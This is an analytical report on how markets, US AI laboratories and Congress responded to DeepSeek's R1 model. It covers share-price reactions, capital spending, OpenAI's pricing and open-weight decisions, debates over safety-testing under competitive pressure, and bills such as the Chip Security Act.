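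The other event studies are less informative. *Silicon Disruption* (2025), a conference paper from New York University, found a significant negative reaction among US semiconductor shares, which was stronger for specialised companies than for the largest ones. *Volatility Clustering in Semiconductor Stock Returns* (Adelabu and Popoola, 2026) examined daily returns of Nvidia, AMD and Intel from 2015 to March 2025 and found that bad news about AI, including the arrival of competitors such as DeepSeek, increased the shares' volatility more than good news did.

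Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026), in *Deepseek's Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers*, examined 11 large technology companies from ten trading days before R1's release to ten days after. They found negative abnormal returns before, during and after the release, and concluded that the launch had disrupted the market. But R1 cannot have caused the negative returns that came before its release. Those returns suggest that something else was depressing these shares or that the study's benchmark did not suit them, and either problem could also explain some of the later negative returns.

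Taboga is more cautious about the January figures. They are raw price changes over a somewhat arbitrary period, and companies were reporting their quarterly earnings at the time. Other news could have deepened or softened the fall, so Taboga does not treat the losses as even an upper limit on DeepSeek's effect. Such caution is more important over longer periods. MarketBeat reports that the technology companies in the S&P 500 lost 4.6 per cent over the whole week, but that week also ended with the White House confirming new tariffs. Nvidia's 17 per cent fall on 27 January is hard to attribute to anything other than DeepSeek, because the average large company's shares rose slightly that day.

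### Spending plans before and after the fall

Nvidia's share price had fallen because investors expected its customers to buy fewer chips. The four largest customers, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon, announced their 2025 spending plans within five weeks of one another, two before the fall and two after.

| Company | Plan for 2025 | Date announced | Before 27 January? | Actual spending in 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of October 2026 |
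|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $80 billion on AI data centres, in the year to June 2025 | 3 January | Yes | $118 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | 24 January | Yes | $72.2 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Alphabet | About $75 billion | 4 February | No | $91.5 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Amazon | About $100 billion | 6 February | No | $134.7 billion | $220 billion |

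The actual figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2026), part of a series in which the investor Charles Fitzgerald tracks these companies' capital expenditure. The 2026 plans come from a later *Follow the CAPEX* instalment (Fitzgerald, 2026).

Microsoft and Meta announced their spending plans before the market fell, so the plans could not have been responses to the fall. Meta announced its plan four days after R1's release and could in principle have been responding to the model, but a company does not draw up a $60 billion budget in four days. Neither company cut its plan when it reported earnings on 29 January, two days after the fall, and Meta raised its planned spending range in April.

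Alphabet and Amazon had a chance to lower their spending plans after the record fall in Nvidia's shares, because they announced them a week or so later. Both still announced large increases over 2024. The fall therefore did not lead either company to hold back, but the increases do not show that DeepSeek led them to spend more. Data centres take years to plan and build, so the companies had probably settled most of the amount earlier.

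Differences in share prices between chip buyers and suppliers help explain why the sell-off did not lead to cuts in AI spending. Only the buyers could decide to buy fewer chips, and their shares had not fallen much. Meta's and Amazon's rose on 27 January. Investors put more pressure on Nvidia and other suppliers, which had no power over their customers' budgets.

### What executives told investors

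Analysts asked about DeepSeek on all four earnings calls. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that DeepSeek had made real innovations, that other developers would adopt them, and that cheaper AI would bring far more demand. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet praised DeepSeek's team and said that falling costs would make more uses of AI practical, and that this justified the investment. Andy Jassy of Amazon said that, in his experience of selling cloud computing, making technology cheaper had never reduced total spending on it, although people often assume it will.

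Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the least definite. He said Meta was still studying DeepSeek's work and hoped to use some of it, and that it was too early to know how it would affect infrastructure spending. But he expected heavy investment to be an advantage over time, partly because Meta would need computing power to serve its billions of users even if training became cheaper.

The four executives gave the commercial reasons one would expect on an earnings call. They had just committed more than $300 billion between them and were unlikely to tell shareholders that a Chinese start-up had made the spending unnecessary. However, their answers are consistent with what the companies later did, and none of the four cited a government request as a reason for the budget.

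Zuckerberg said that the world would settle on one open-source standard for AI, and that an American standard was important for America's advantage. Meta published the best-known American open-weight models, so the argument also favoured its products. The remark shows how easily a company can describe a commercial rivalry as a national one, even to an audience that mainly wants to hear about profits.

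Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, did suggest some restraint on 29 January, when she said that capital expenditure would grow more slowly in the financial year starting in July 2025. She did not attribute the slowdown to DeepSeek, and Microsoft went on to spend much more than her forecast implied.

### What the companies spent

All four companies spent well over their first plans for 2025, with a combined total of $416 billion against about $320 billion planned. Part of the gap arises because Fitzgerald counts equipment acquired through finance leases and Microsoft's plan covered a different twelve months. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives a lower total of $359 billion, from Bloomberg's calculations, which is still more than planned.

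The increases continued into 2026. In February Amazon announced a spending plan for the year well above Wall Street's estimates, according to Angelo (2026). By October the four companies had raised their combined plans from about $640 billion to between $720 billion and $740 billion, Fitzgerald reports, and had already spent more than $515 billion. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash each quarter than their businesses brought in.

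Nvidia received much of this money. Taboga puts Nvidia's revenue at $44 billion for the three months to April 2025 and $82 billion for the same months a year later. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Investors who sold in January 2025 because they expected chip sales to shrink were wrong, at least over the next 21 months.

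The growth rates give little support to the idea that R1 raised spending by frightening American companies into building faster. Epoch AI found that large technology companies' capital expenditure grew by about 72 per cent a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, so the trend was well under way 18 months before R1. The company growth rates in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* imply that the four companies together spent about 66 per cent more in 2025 than in 2024, slightly below the trend. Their plans for 2026 imply growth of about 75 per cent, slightly above it.

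Spending grew no faster in the year after R1 than before it, which is evidence against the claim that DeepSeek set off the spending boom. This steady trend doesn't prove that R1 had no effect. Spending might have slowed in 2025 without it, or R1 might have led some companies to spend more and others to spend less.

### Whether cheaper AI raised the demand for chips

In a post on X around the time of the sell-off, Nadella called this argument the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power made engines worth using in many more places. If AI follows the same pattern, models that need fewer chips for each answer could increase total chip purchases.

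This need not happen. It depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand. Suppose that better engineering cuts both the computing needed for each token and its price to one *k*th of what they were, and that the elasticity is *e*. Then:

use rises by a factor of *k*^*e*

total computing changes by a factor of *k*^(*e* − 1)

If the price falls to a tenth and the elasticity is 0.7, people use five times as many tokens but need half as much computing. If the elasticity is 1.3, they use 20 times as many tokens and need twice as much computing. Greater efficiency raises the demand for chips only if the elasticity is greater than 1. The investors who sold Nvidia shares and the executives who kept buying its chips were in effect disagreeing about the elasticity.

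R1's low price also came partly from DeepSeek's thin profit margin. When a company lowers its price by accepting less profit, each token needs as much computing as before, so any increase in use requires more chips. The executives therefore had the better argument on this point, however elastic demand was.

Taboga regards what followed as an example of the Jevons paradox, and supports this with estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. The figures below are in trillions of tokens a week. The third column covers models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that are closed, meaning users cannot download them.

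| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from four US companies | US companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use rose 14-fold in the first year and about 109-fold in 18 months. Use of closed models rose 39-fold, so cheaper open-weight models did not shrink the market for them. The fear that a fixed amount of demand would simply move to cheaper models was wrong.

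OpenRouter's figures are weaker evidence that low prices caused the growth. The service handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and its traffic rises when developers switch to it from other suppliers. Tokens are also an inconsistent measure of useful work, because reasoning models and agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, use far more tokens per task than the chatbots of early 2025.

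The timing of the growth also counts against the idea that cheap models like R1 drove it. Closed models from the four US companies supplied about 61 per cent of the growth between January 2025 and January 2026. Their share fell to 17 per cent only in the following six months, long after the companies had set their budgets for 2025. Some of those closed models were inexpensive, so price may still have mattered. But Taboga also cites a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025, in which closed models handled about 80 per cent of the traffic even though their users paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models. Most customers in R1's first year evidently wanted something other than the lowest price.

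Technology companies also needed data centres to deliver computing power that customers had already signed contracts for. At the end of September 2025, Amazon's cloud business had $200 billion of unfilled orders and Google's had $155 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). These orders could have resulted from cheaper AI, better AI, or each large company's fear of being left behind by the others, and it is impossible to separate these causes by looking at total spending. So although the Jevons argument explains why spending did not have to fall, it has not been shown to explain the rise.

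### Private investors in the AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading independent US laboratories, were private, so their investors could not sell within minutes as shareholders in public companies could. Taboga lists no market price for either in January 2025. The nearest equivalent was SoftBank's share price, which fell 8.3 per cent in Tokyo. SoftBank was already an investor in OpenAI.

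Investors showed no sign of alarm in the laboratories' next fundraising rounds. OpenAI had raised money in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. On 30 January 2025, three days after the market fall, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was in talks to raise up to $40 billion more, with SoftBank as the main investor. OpenAI announced the deal on 31 March at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly double the October figure. SoftBank led the round even though its own shareholders had reacted to DeepSeek by selling weeks earlier.

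Anthropic is the better test because the press had reported the terms of its funding round before R1 came out. In early January it was in talks to raise $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion. On 3 March it announced that it had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Investors therefore put in more money than first reported, at almost the same valuation, after seeing R1, the market fall and the debate about cheap models.

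Private valuations are an imprecise measure of investors' confidence. Companies and investors negotiate them over weeks, and new investors usually have a right to be repaid before other shareholders, so they can agree to a high valuation with less risk than it suggests. Investors who had lost confidence also had no easy way to show it except by not investing. Even so, a laboratory should have struggled to raise billions if its investors believed that anyone could now match its models for $6 million, and neither company struggled.

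## What the US AI laboratories changed

R1 competed most directly with OpenAI, because it did much of what o1 did for a small fraction of the price. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on the night of Monday 27 January, a few hours after Nvidia's record fall. He called R1 impressive for its price, welcomed the new competitor and added "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reports that he also said computing power mattered more than ever to OpenAI's success. OpenAI was seeking billions of dollars from investors, so Altman had a reason to say this whatever he thought of R1.

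Laboratories choose their own release dates, prices and safety tests. Officials could influence these decisions only by persuading or pressing the companies, which should have left evidence of contact. It is harder to tell whether competition among the companies would have led to the same changes anyway.

### Release dates

Altman's promise to bring releases forward is the clearest public statement that DeepSeek would change a US laboratory's schedule, but it is hard to find a release that came out earlier than planned.

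Four days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on a schedule it had set before R1 came out. When OpenAI previewed the model on 20 December 2024, it planned to launch it around the end of January, Quartz reported. On 17 January, three days before R1's release, Altman said that OpenAI had finalised o3-mini and would launch it in a couple of weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI finalises 'o3 mini' reasoning AI model version, to launch it soon* (2025). The release therefore fails the timing test, although Mercer and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had deployed o3-mini in response to R1, and the headline of Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025) suggests the same.

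Altman may have had other products in mind. On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. Mercer and colleagues mention a conjecture that DeepSeek would force OpenAI to rush its next release, but they think it is too early to tell. Google had launched a tool with the same name and purpose in December, which gave OpenAI a reason to hurry before R1 came out.

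OpenAI released the full-sized o3 later than planned. In December 2024 it had expected to release the model shortly after o3-mini. In February Altman said the company would not release o3 separately, but he reversed that decision in April, and the model came out on 16 April. If R1 had made OpenAI speed up generally, o3 should have been among the first models it released sooner, because it was the company's strongest competitor to R1. OpenAI may have brought forward something it had never announced, but the public record contains no example.

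### Free access and lower prices

OpenAI had fixed o3-mini's launch date before R1 came out, but it could still decide afterwards who would get the model and what they would pay. Altman's message of 17 January about the launch had not mentioned free users. On 23 January, three days after DeepSeek began offering R1 free in its own app, he announced that users of the free version of ChatGPT would get o3-mini, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users* (2025). OpenAI had never given free users a reasoning model before.

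The market fall cannot have caused OpenAI's decision to offer its latest reasoning model to free ChatGPT users, because Altman announced the decision four days before the fall. Competition from DeepSeek fits the timing well. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Latest Reasoning Model to ChatGPT Free* points out that the launch also followed Microsoft's addition of o1 to its own chatbot. But Microsoft made o1 free to all its users on 29 January, six days after Altman's announcement, so Microsoft's move explains OpenAI's decision only if OpenAI knew about it in advance.

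OpenAI also raised the daily message limit for many paying customers from 50 with o1-mini, its earlier small model, to 150 with o3-mini. For developers, o3-mini cost 63 per cent less than o1-mini and 93 per cent less than o1, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini, Bringing Smarter, Faster, and Cheaper Reasoning AI*. Prices below are per million tokens, and the o3-mini score is for its highest effort setting.

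| | R1 | o3-mini | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of input | $0.55 | $1.10 | about $3 | $15 |
| Price of output | $2.19 | $4.40 | about $12 | $60 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 83.6% | 63.6% | 79.2% |

With o3-mini, developers could now get o1's mathematical ability from OpenAI for about twice R1's price per token, instead of 27 times. The gap in total cost was somewhat wider because o3-mini uses more tokens at high effort.

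OpenAI would probably have charged less for o3-mini than for o1 even without R1. Its launch announcement does not mention DeepSeek and presents the price as part of a longer decline, of 95 per cent per token since GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement also describes o3-mini as "maintaining the low cost" of o1-mini, although its price was 63 per cent lower. OpenAI may have settled the price late, after writing that line, but the line may also just be loose marketing copy.

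Mercer and colleagues wrote in early February that OpenAI had cut its prices twice in recent days, but they did not name the products. *Reasoning in High Gear*, which compares o3-mini with o1, shows that the price of o1 had not changed. OpenAI had instead added o3-mini as a cheaper product, which let it compete for developers who might switch to R1 while charging its other customers the same as before.

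### Visible reasoning

R1 showed users its reasoning before it gave an answer. OpenAI showed only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly because competitors could train their own models on the full text. On 31 January, OpenAI staff took questions on Reddit, and several users asked to see more. Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, hinted that OpenAI would show more but said that revealing everything would make its models easier to copy, according to Business Today (2025). Altman told one user that a more detailed version was coming soon, and credited R1 with changing OpenAI's thinking. OpenAI began showing more of the reasoning within a week, according to *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025).

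Altman's answer is the strongest evidence from the laboratories that DeepSeek influenced them. A chief executive has little reason to credit a rival with a change that the company would have made anyway. OpenAI's official explanation, reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, was that users wanted to understand how the model reached its answers. That is compatible with Altman's answer, since many of those users had just seen R1 show its reasoning.

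Some of OpenAI's rivals let users see their models' reasoning before R1's full release. On 20 December the programmer Simon Willison listed three competing reasoning models that were already available: Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and an early preview of R1. All three displayed their reasoning, but OpenAI kept o1's hidden. It changed its policy only after R1 became popular with the public, which suggests that it was responding more to the number of users who might leave than to the feature itself.

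Concern about Chinese copying gave OpenAI a reason to show less of its models' reasoning. Two days before the Reddit session, the company had suggested that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and it said it was working with the US government to protect them. OpenAI compromised by displaying a rewritten version of the reasoning and keeping the original hidden, so the fear of copying limited what it revealed but did not stop it from showing more.

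### The turn to open weights

Altman's best-known comment on DeepSeek came from the same session. When a user asked about releasing model weights, he replied that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed a different open-source strategy. Fortune quoted the remark in its headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). But in the full answer, which Willison (2025) reproduces, Altman also said that this was his personal view, that some colleagues disagreed, and that the question was not OpenAI's highest priority. He also conceded that OpenAI would have "less of a lead" than in previous years, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*.

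Two months later, releasing an open-weight model had become a higher priority for OpenAI. On 31 March Altman announced that the company would release its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On 5 August it released two reasoning models under the name gpt-oss.

The timing and Altman's words suggest that R1 contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that without the release, developers around the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He called this a large factor in the decision, though not the only one. By then, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai had also released strong open-weight models between April and July, as Taboga notes. R1 therefore explains Altman's change of mind in January better than it explains the release in August.

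Industry specialists interviewed in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day* (Goldman, 2025) gave several reasons, unrelated to DeepSeek, for OpenAI to release an open model. A model that ran only in the cloud could not serve a bank that wanted to keep customer data on its own computers, or a manufacturer that wanted AI in machines with no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, thought an open model would also help OpenAI sell its other services to such customers. Naveen Rao of Databricks doubted that the decision was a big reaction to DeepSeek and thought OpenAI wanted to take influence among developers away from Meta. Databricks sells tools for building on open models, so Rao had an interest in presenting open models as something customers wanted regardless of DeepSeek.

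Altman's announcement supports the idea that rivalry with Meta was a motive. He promised that OpenAI would not bar services with more than 700 million monthly users from using its model, a clear reference to a restriction in Meta's licence for Llama. All these reasons for releasing an open-weight model are commercial, but most of them already applied in 2024, when OpenAI released no such language model, so they don't explain why it changed its mind in early 2025.

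OpenAI also gave competition with China as a reason. On the day of the announcement, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote that the United States needed a balance of open and closed models for "democratic AI" to prevail over China's authoritarian version. Goldman points out that OpenAI had previously argued against open models on the grounds that Chinese firms could use them to improve their own. Competition with China could justify either policy, so it is unlikely to explain why OpenAI changed its position. In its AI Action Plan, the White House encouraged American companies to release open-weight models, but the plan came out in July 2025, nearly four months after Altman's announcement.

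OpenAI was careful to protect its paid products. Rao had predicted a model that was "big — but not too big", and gpt-oss was small enough to run on modest hardware, including some home computers. Two days after releasing it, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a much stronger model that it kept closed.

Taboga counts OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron among the American responses to open-weight competition. But Google and Nvidia had begun their series before R1, so only OpenAI reversed its policy afterwards.

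### Meta and Google

Meta's position was different because it already gave its models away. R1 was also free, and it was better at reasoning than any Llama model. The Information reported on 26 January that Meta had set up four teams to study DeepSeek. Two were to work out how DeepSeek had cut the cost of training and running its models, the third was to investigate DeepSeek's training data, and the fourth was to consider whether Meta should redesign Llama. A few days earlier, someone claiming to be a Meta employee had written on Blind, an anonymous forum for workers, that the alarm at Meta began with V3.

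Meta's engineers were therefore reacting before investors did, and Meta's shares rose on the day the market fell. The commercial pressure here came from competition between products, not from shareholders. If the Blind post was genuine, Meta also took V3 seriously several weeks before the wider public had heard of DeepSeek.

The effect on Meta's products is less certain. Llama 4, released on 5 April, was the first Llama to use a mixture of experts, a design that DeepSeek's V3 also used. Meta may have learned from DeepSeek, but the design was already well known. Mercer and colleagues trace it to a Google translation system of 2020 and to Mixtral, which the French company Mistral released in early 2024.

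Google's record shows little response to R1. It released an improved Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 21 January, a day after R1 and too soon to be a reply. On 5 February it released Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite at $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, about a seventh of R1's price. Google had charged the same for the previous version, Gemini 1.5 Flash, since 2024, so this was not a price cut. Neither was a reasoning model, so neither was a full substitute for R1. But Google already sold AI very cheaply, so it had less reason than OpenAI to change its prices after R1.

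### Bengio's argument about safety

Users gained if DeepSeek's main effect was cheaper chatbots, but the more serious worry was that it would make the laboratories less careful. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chaired the first *International AI Safety Report*, argued in the Guardian in late January 2025 that a company can be prudent when it believes it is far ahead, because it expects to stay ahead. Once it believes that a rival has caught up, it feels a need to speed up and may give less attention to safety.

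A company that thinks it is six months ahead can spend three months testing a model and still expect to release it first. If its lead shrinks to one month, it would lose first place by running the same tests. This reasoning assumes that being first is valuable, that testing delays release, and that nobody forces its rivals to test as well.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes an economic argument that a race reduces spending on safety. A company will spend on responsible development until another dollar would bring a better return elsewhere. Speed is worth more in a race, so the company reaches that point sooner. The paper assumes that safety work speeds up development less than other spending does. That is plausible for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but less so for training a model to follow instructions reliably, which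 customers will pay for.

At the launch of the report in Paris on 6 February, Bengio said that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety", according to Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). He also warned, in VinFuture Prize's *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, that "AI superpowers" could overlook safety as they tried to outpace each other. His warnings cover both companies and states, so evidence that companies took less care would not by itself show whether market or government pressure was responsible.

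Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people choosing between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. It mainly found that falling behind led to unsafe choices. Bengio's argument is slightly different because it is about a leader whose lead has shrunk. In January 2025 the experiment's finding would apply better to Meta than to OpenAI, which had already announced o3 and still expected to stay ahead. People playing a game also risk much less than a company that could harm its customers or face lawsuits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the sensible point that competition does not always reduce safety and that researchers have to show the effect in each setting.

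### What happened to safety testing

The release of o3-mini is a poor test of Bengio's argument, because OpenAI did most of the safety work before R1. In December it invited outside researchers to test the model, and it had a final version by 17 January. OpenAI said it had assessed the risks the same way as for o1.

The launch of deep research fits Bengio's argument better. OpenAI released the tool to its highest-paying subscribers on 2 February but did not publish the system card, which describes a model's risks and safety tests, until 25 February. However, OpenAI may have done the tests before the launch and written them up later. OpenAI also did not cite DeepSeek, and Google's similar tool was the more direct competitor.

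The most serious report came in April 2025, when the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, and the report named Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as rivals, but not DeepSeek.

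OpenAI had also shortened its safety testing before R1 came out. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that competition was driving a race to the bottom. It cites that article, the closure of OpenAI's "superalignment" team in May 2024, and later reports that companies published safety evaluations only after releasing their models. These examples support the view that competition makes companies less careful, but they also show that rivalry among American companies was enough to have that effect.

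**Google's late documentation.** Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. It published a short one about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety, but did not mention DeepSeek in its explanation. Google was trying to overtake OpenAI at the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro immediately topped public rankings, so rivalry with OpenAI explains the haste at least as well as competition from DeepSeek does.

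On 15 April OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm.

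OpenAI's framework names no company, though its clause about careless rivals could easily have been written with DeepSeek in mind, since anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. R1 would not have triggered the clause, because OpenAI had rated o1, a model of similar ability, as only a medium risk. The idea was already circulating among American laboratories, and Anthropic had put a similar provision in its safety policy in October 2024, three months before R1. DeepSeek may still have made OpenAI readier to adopt it.

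In July 2025 Altman went against the pattern by postponing gpt-oss. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests because it could not recall the weights once they were public. Bengio's argument implies that OpenAI would rush this release, since gpt-oss was the OpenAI product that competed most directly with Chinese models. OpenAI may have had other reasons for the delay, such as improving the model, but it accepted a later launch in a market where DeepSeek and others were already established.

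The evidence therefore supports Bengio's general argument better than the claim that DeepSeek made American laboratories less careful. None of the safety documents mentions DeepSeek, but that alone is weak evidence, because a company would be unlikely to write that it had cut its tests to keep up with a Chinese rival. The people who spoke to the Financial Times did not mention DeepSeek either, which is stronger evidence because they were anonymous, were criticising OpenAI, and had no obvious reason to leave DeepSeek out.

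*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the next edition of Bengio's report, describes the problem without relying on DeepSeek. A company that delays a model to test it further may lose customers to less cautious competitors, and there is little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long run. OpenAI's Charter had warned of the same danger years earlier, describing a race "without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

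### Which changes came from which pressure

The best-supported effect of R1 is OpenAI's decision to show users its models' reasoning, because Altman credited R1 and OpenAI had ignored earlier rivals that offered the same feature. R1 probably also led OpenAI to offer o3-mini for free, although the only evidence is the timing. It may have lowered o3-mini's price too, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what it had planned to charge. In each case, the commercial pressure came from users and developers who could switch to DeepSeek. OpenAI would have released o3-mini at the end of January anyway. Google's low prices and the shortening of safety tests also began before R1.

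The open-weight decision is harder to classify. OpenAI wanted developers to build on its models instead of Chinese ones. This is an ordinary commercial aim, but OpenAI described it in national terms to an audience that included officials. There is no sign that an official asked for the release.

Among the laboratories' changes, OpenAI's tighter security comes closest to a response to state pressure. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had limited which employees could discuss new models and had kept sensitive systems off the internet. It had sped up this work, the newspaper reported, after accusing DeepSeek of copying. US officials had been warning technology companies about Chinese espionage, so government and market pressures both favored tighter security. But a company with valuable secrets would want to protect them even without such warnings.

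The differences between laboratories also point to commercial pressure. OpenAI and Meta, whose products R1 could most easily replace, reacted most visibly. Anthropic sold mainly to businesses and programmers, and when it released its first reasoning model in February 2025, it kept the previous version's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the most outspoken in the industry about the threat from China. If national security had driven the laboratories' product decisions, Anthropic should have changed more than it did.

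## What Congress did

By the summer of 2025, members of Congress had made speeches about DeepSeek, investigated it and introduced several bills aimed at it or at Chinese AI in general. None of this activity was policy. A bill binds nobody until both chambers pass it and the president signs it, and most bills never leave committee. Congress did not pass a law on DeepSeek until December 2025, eleven months after R1 came out.

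### Schumer's "Sputnik moment"

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, raised DeepSeek on 27 January, the day of the market fall. He noted that people were calling the news AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that started the space race in 1957 (Schumer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Congressional Record, 2025). In a longer speech the next day, he said that DeepSeek's chatbot ran more efficiently than American ones, had cost much less to develop and had reached the top of Apple's app rankings (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*). He concluded that China was catching up. He did not mention share prices or the security of users' data in either speech.

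Schumer also got the dates wrong. On 27 January, a week after R1's release, he referred to "today's announcement" and said the app had topped the rankings within hours, when it had taken six days. He seems to have mistaken the burst of news coverage for the release. That would be surprising if Senate leaders were following Chinese models closely, but it is consistent with markets alerting Congress to R1, or with markets and Congress reacting to a common cause.

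His reasons slightly favour a common cause, because the app ranking and the low cost were already news before Wall Street opened. But a senator calling for a national effort has little reason to dwell on investors' losses, even if headlines about those losses prompted the speech. The same caution applies to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), which compared US government texts on DeepSeek with Reddit discussions. Officials treated Nvidia's chips as a supply the US could restrict but had not fully controlled, while Reddit users talked about Nvidia's share price. The comparison is good evidence of how officials justified their positions, but weaker evidence of what first caught their attention.

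Several members used DeepSeek to support positions they already held. Schumer said DeepSeek was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress. At a House hearing in April, the Democrat Zoe Lofgren criticised the Trump administration's cuts to federal research agencies, according to TechTarget's *Policymakers weigh U.S.-China AI competition after DeepSeek*.

### Four bills

| Bill | Introduced | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Last known position |
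|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act (S. 321) | 29 January 2025 | Josh Hawley (Republican) | Ban trade in AI technology with China and investment in certain Chinese AI organisations | In committee, April 2025 |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act (H.R. 1121) | 7 February 2025 | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Darin LaHood (Republican) | Ban executive agencies from using DeepSeek | In committee, June 2026 |
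| Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) | 15 May 2025 | Bill Huizenga (Republican), Bill Foster (Democrat) | Require ways of detecting smuggled AI chips | Through House committee; under negotiation for the annual defence bill, November 2026 |
| No Adversarial AI Act | June 2025 | John Moolenaar (Republican), Raja Krishnamoorthi (Democrat) | Ban AI from foreign adversaries on federal systems | Not passed, October 2026 |

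Hawley's bill was the quickest and most sweeping. It would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. Read literally, the import ban might cover an American developer who downloaded R1. The bill would also stop Americans from investing in or lending to Chinese "entities of concern" that work on AI. In April 2025, Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* listed it among several bills on technology exports to China, all still in committee.

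Gottheimer and LaHood proposed a much narrower bill, which would ban DeepSeek on government devices. Fortune (2025) reported that it followed researchers' discovery of hidden code in DeepSeek's website that could send users' data to China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned telecoms company. Brown (2025), in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, also mentioned fears of surveillance and misinformation. The sponsors could copy the existing ban on TikTok on federal devices, which helps explain how they produced a bill within three weeks of R1's release. The official text, U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1121* (2025), lists a long bipartisan group of sponsors, but the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* shows no action since the House referred the bill to committee the day it was introduced.

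The Chip Security Act has advanced furthest of the four. FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill, lists a matching Senate version by Republican Tom Cotton. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have ended up somewhere they are not allowed. Companies might have to allow inspections, attest to where the chips are, or build chips that report their own location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

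The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 (Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, *UNANIMOUS*). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the United States needed to be sure that exported chips did not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Sen. Banks's office reported in July that senators planned to add the bill, with two other chip bills, to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that Congress passes every year (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In mid-November negotiators were still discussing it and expected a final text in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

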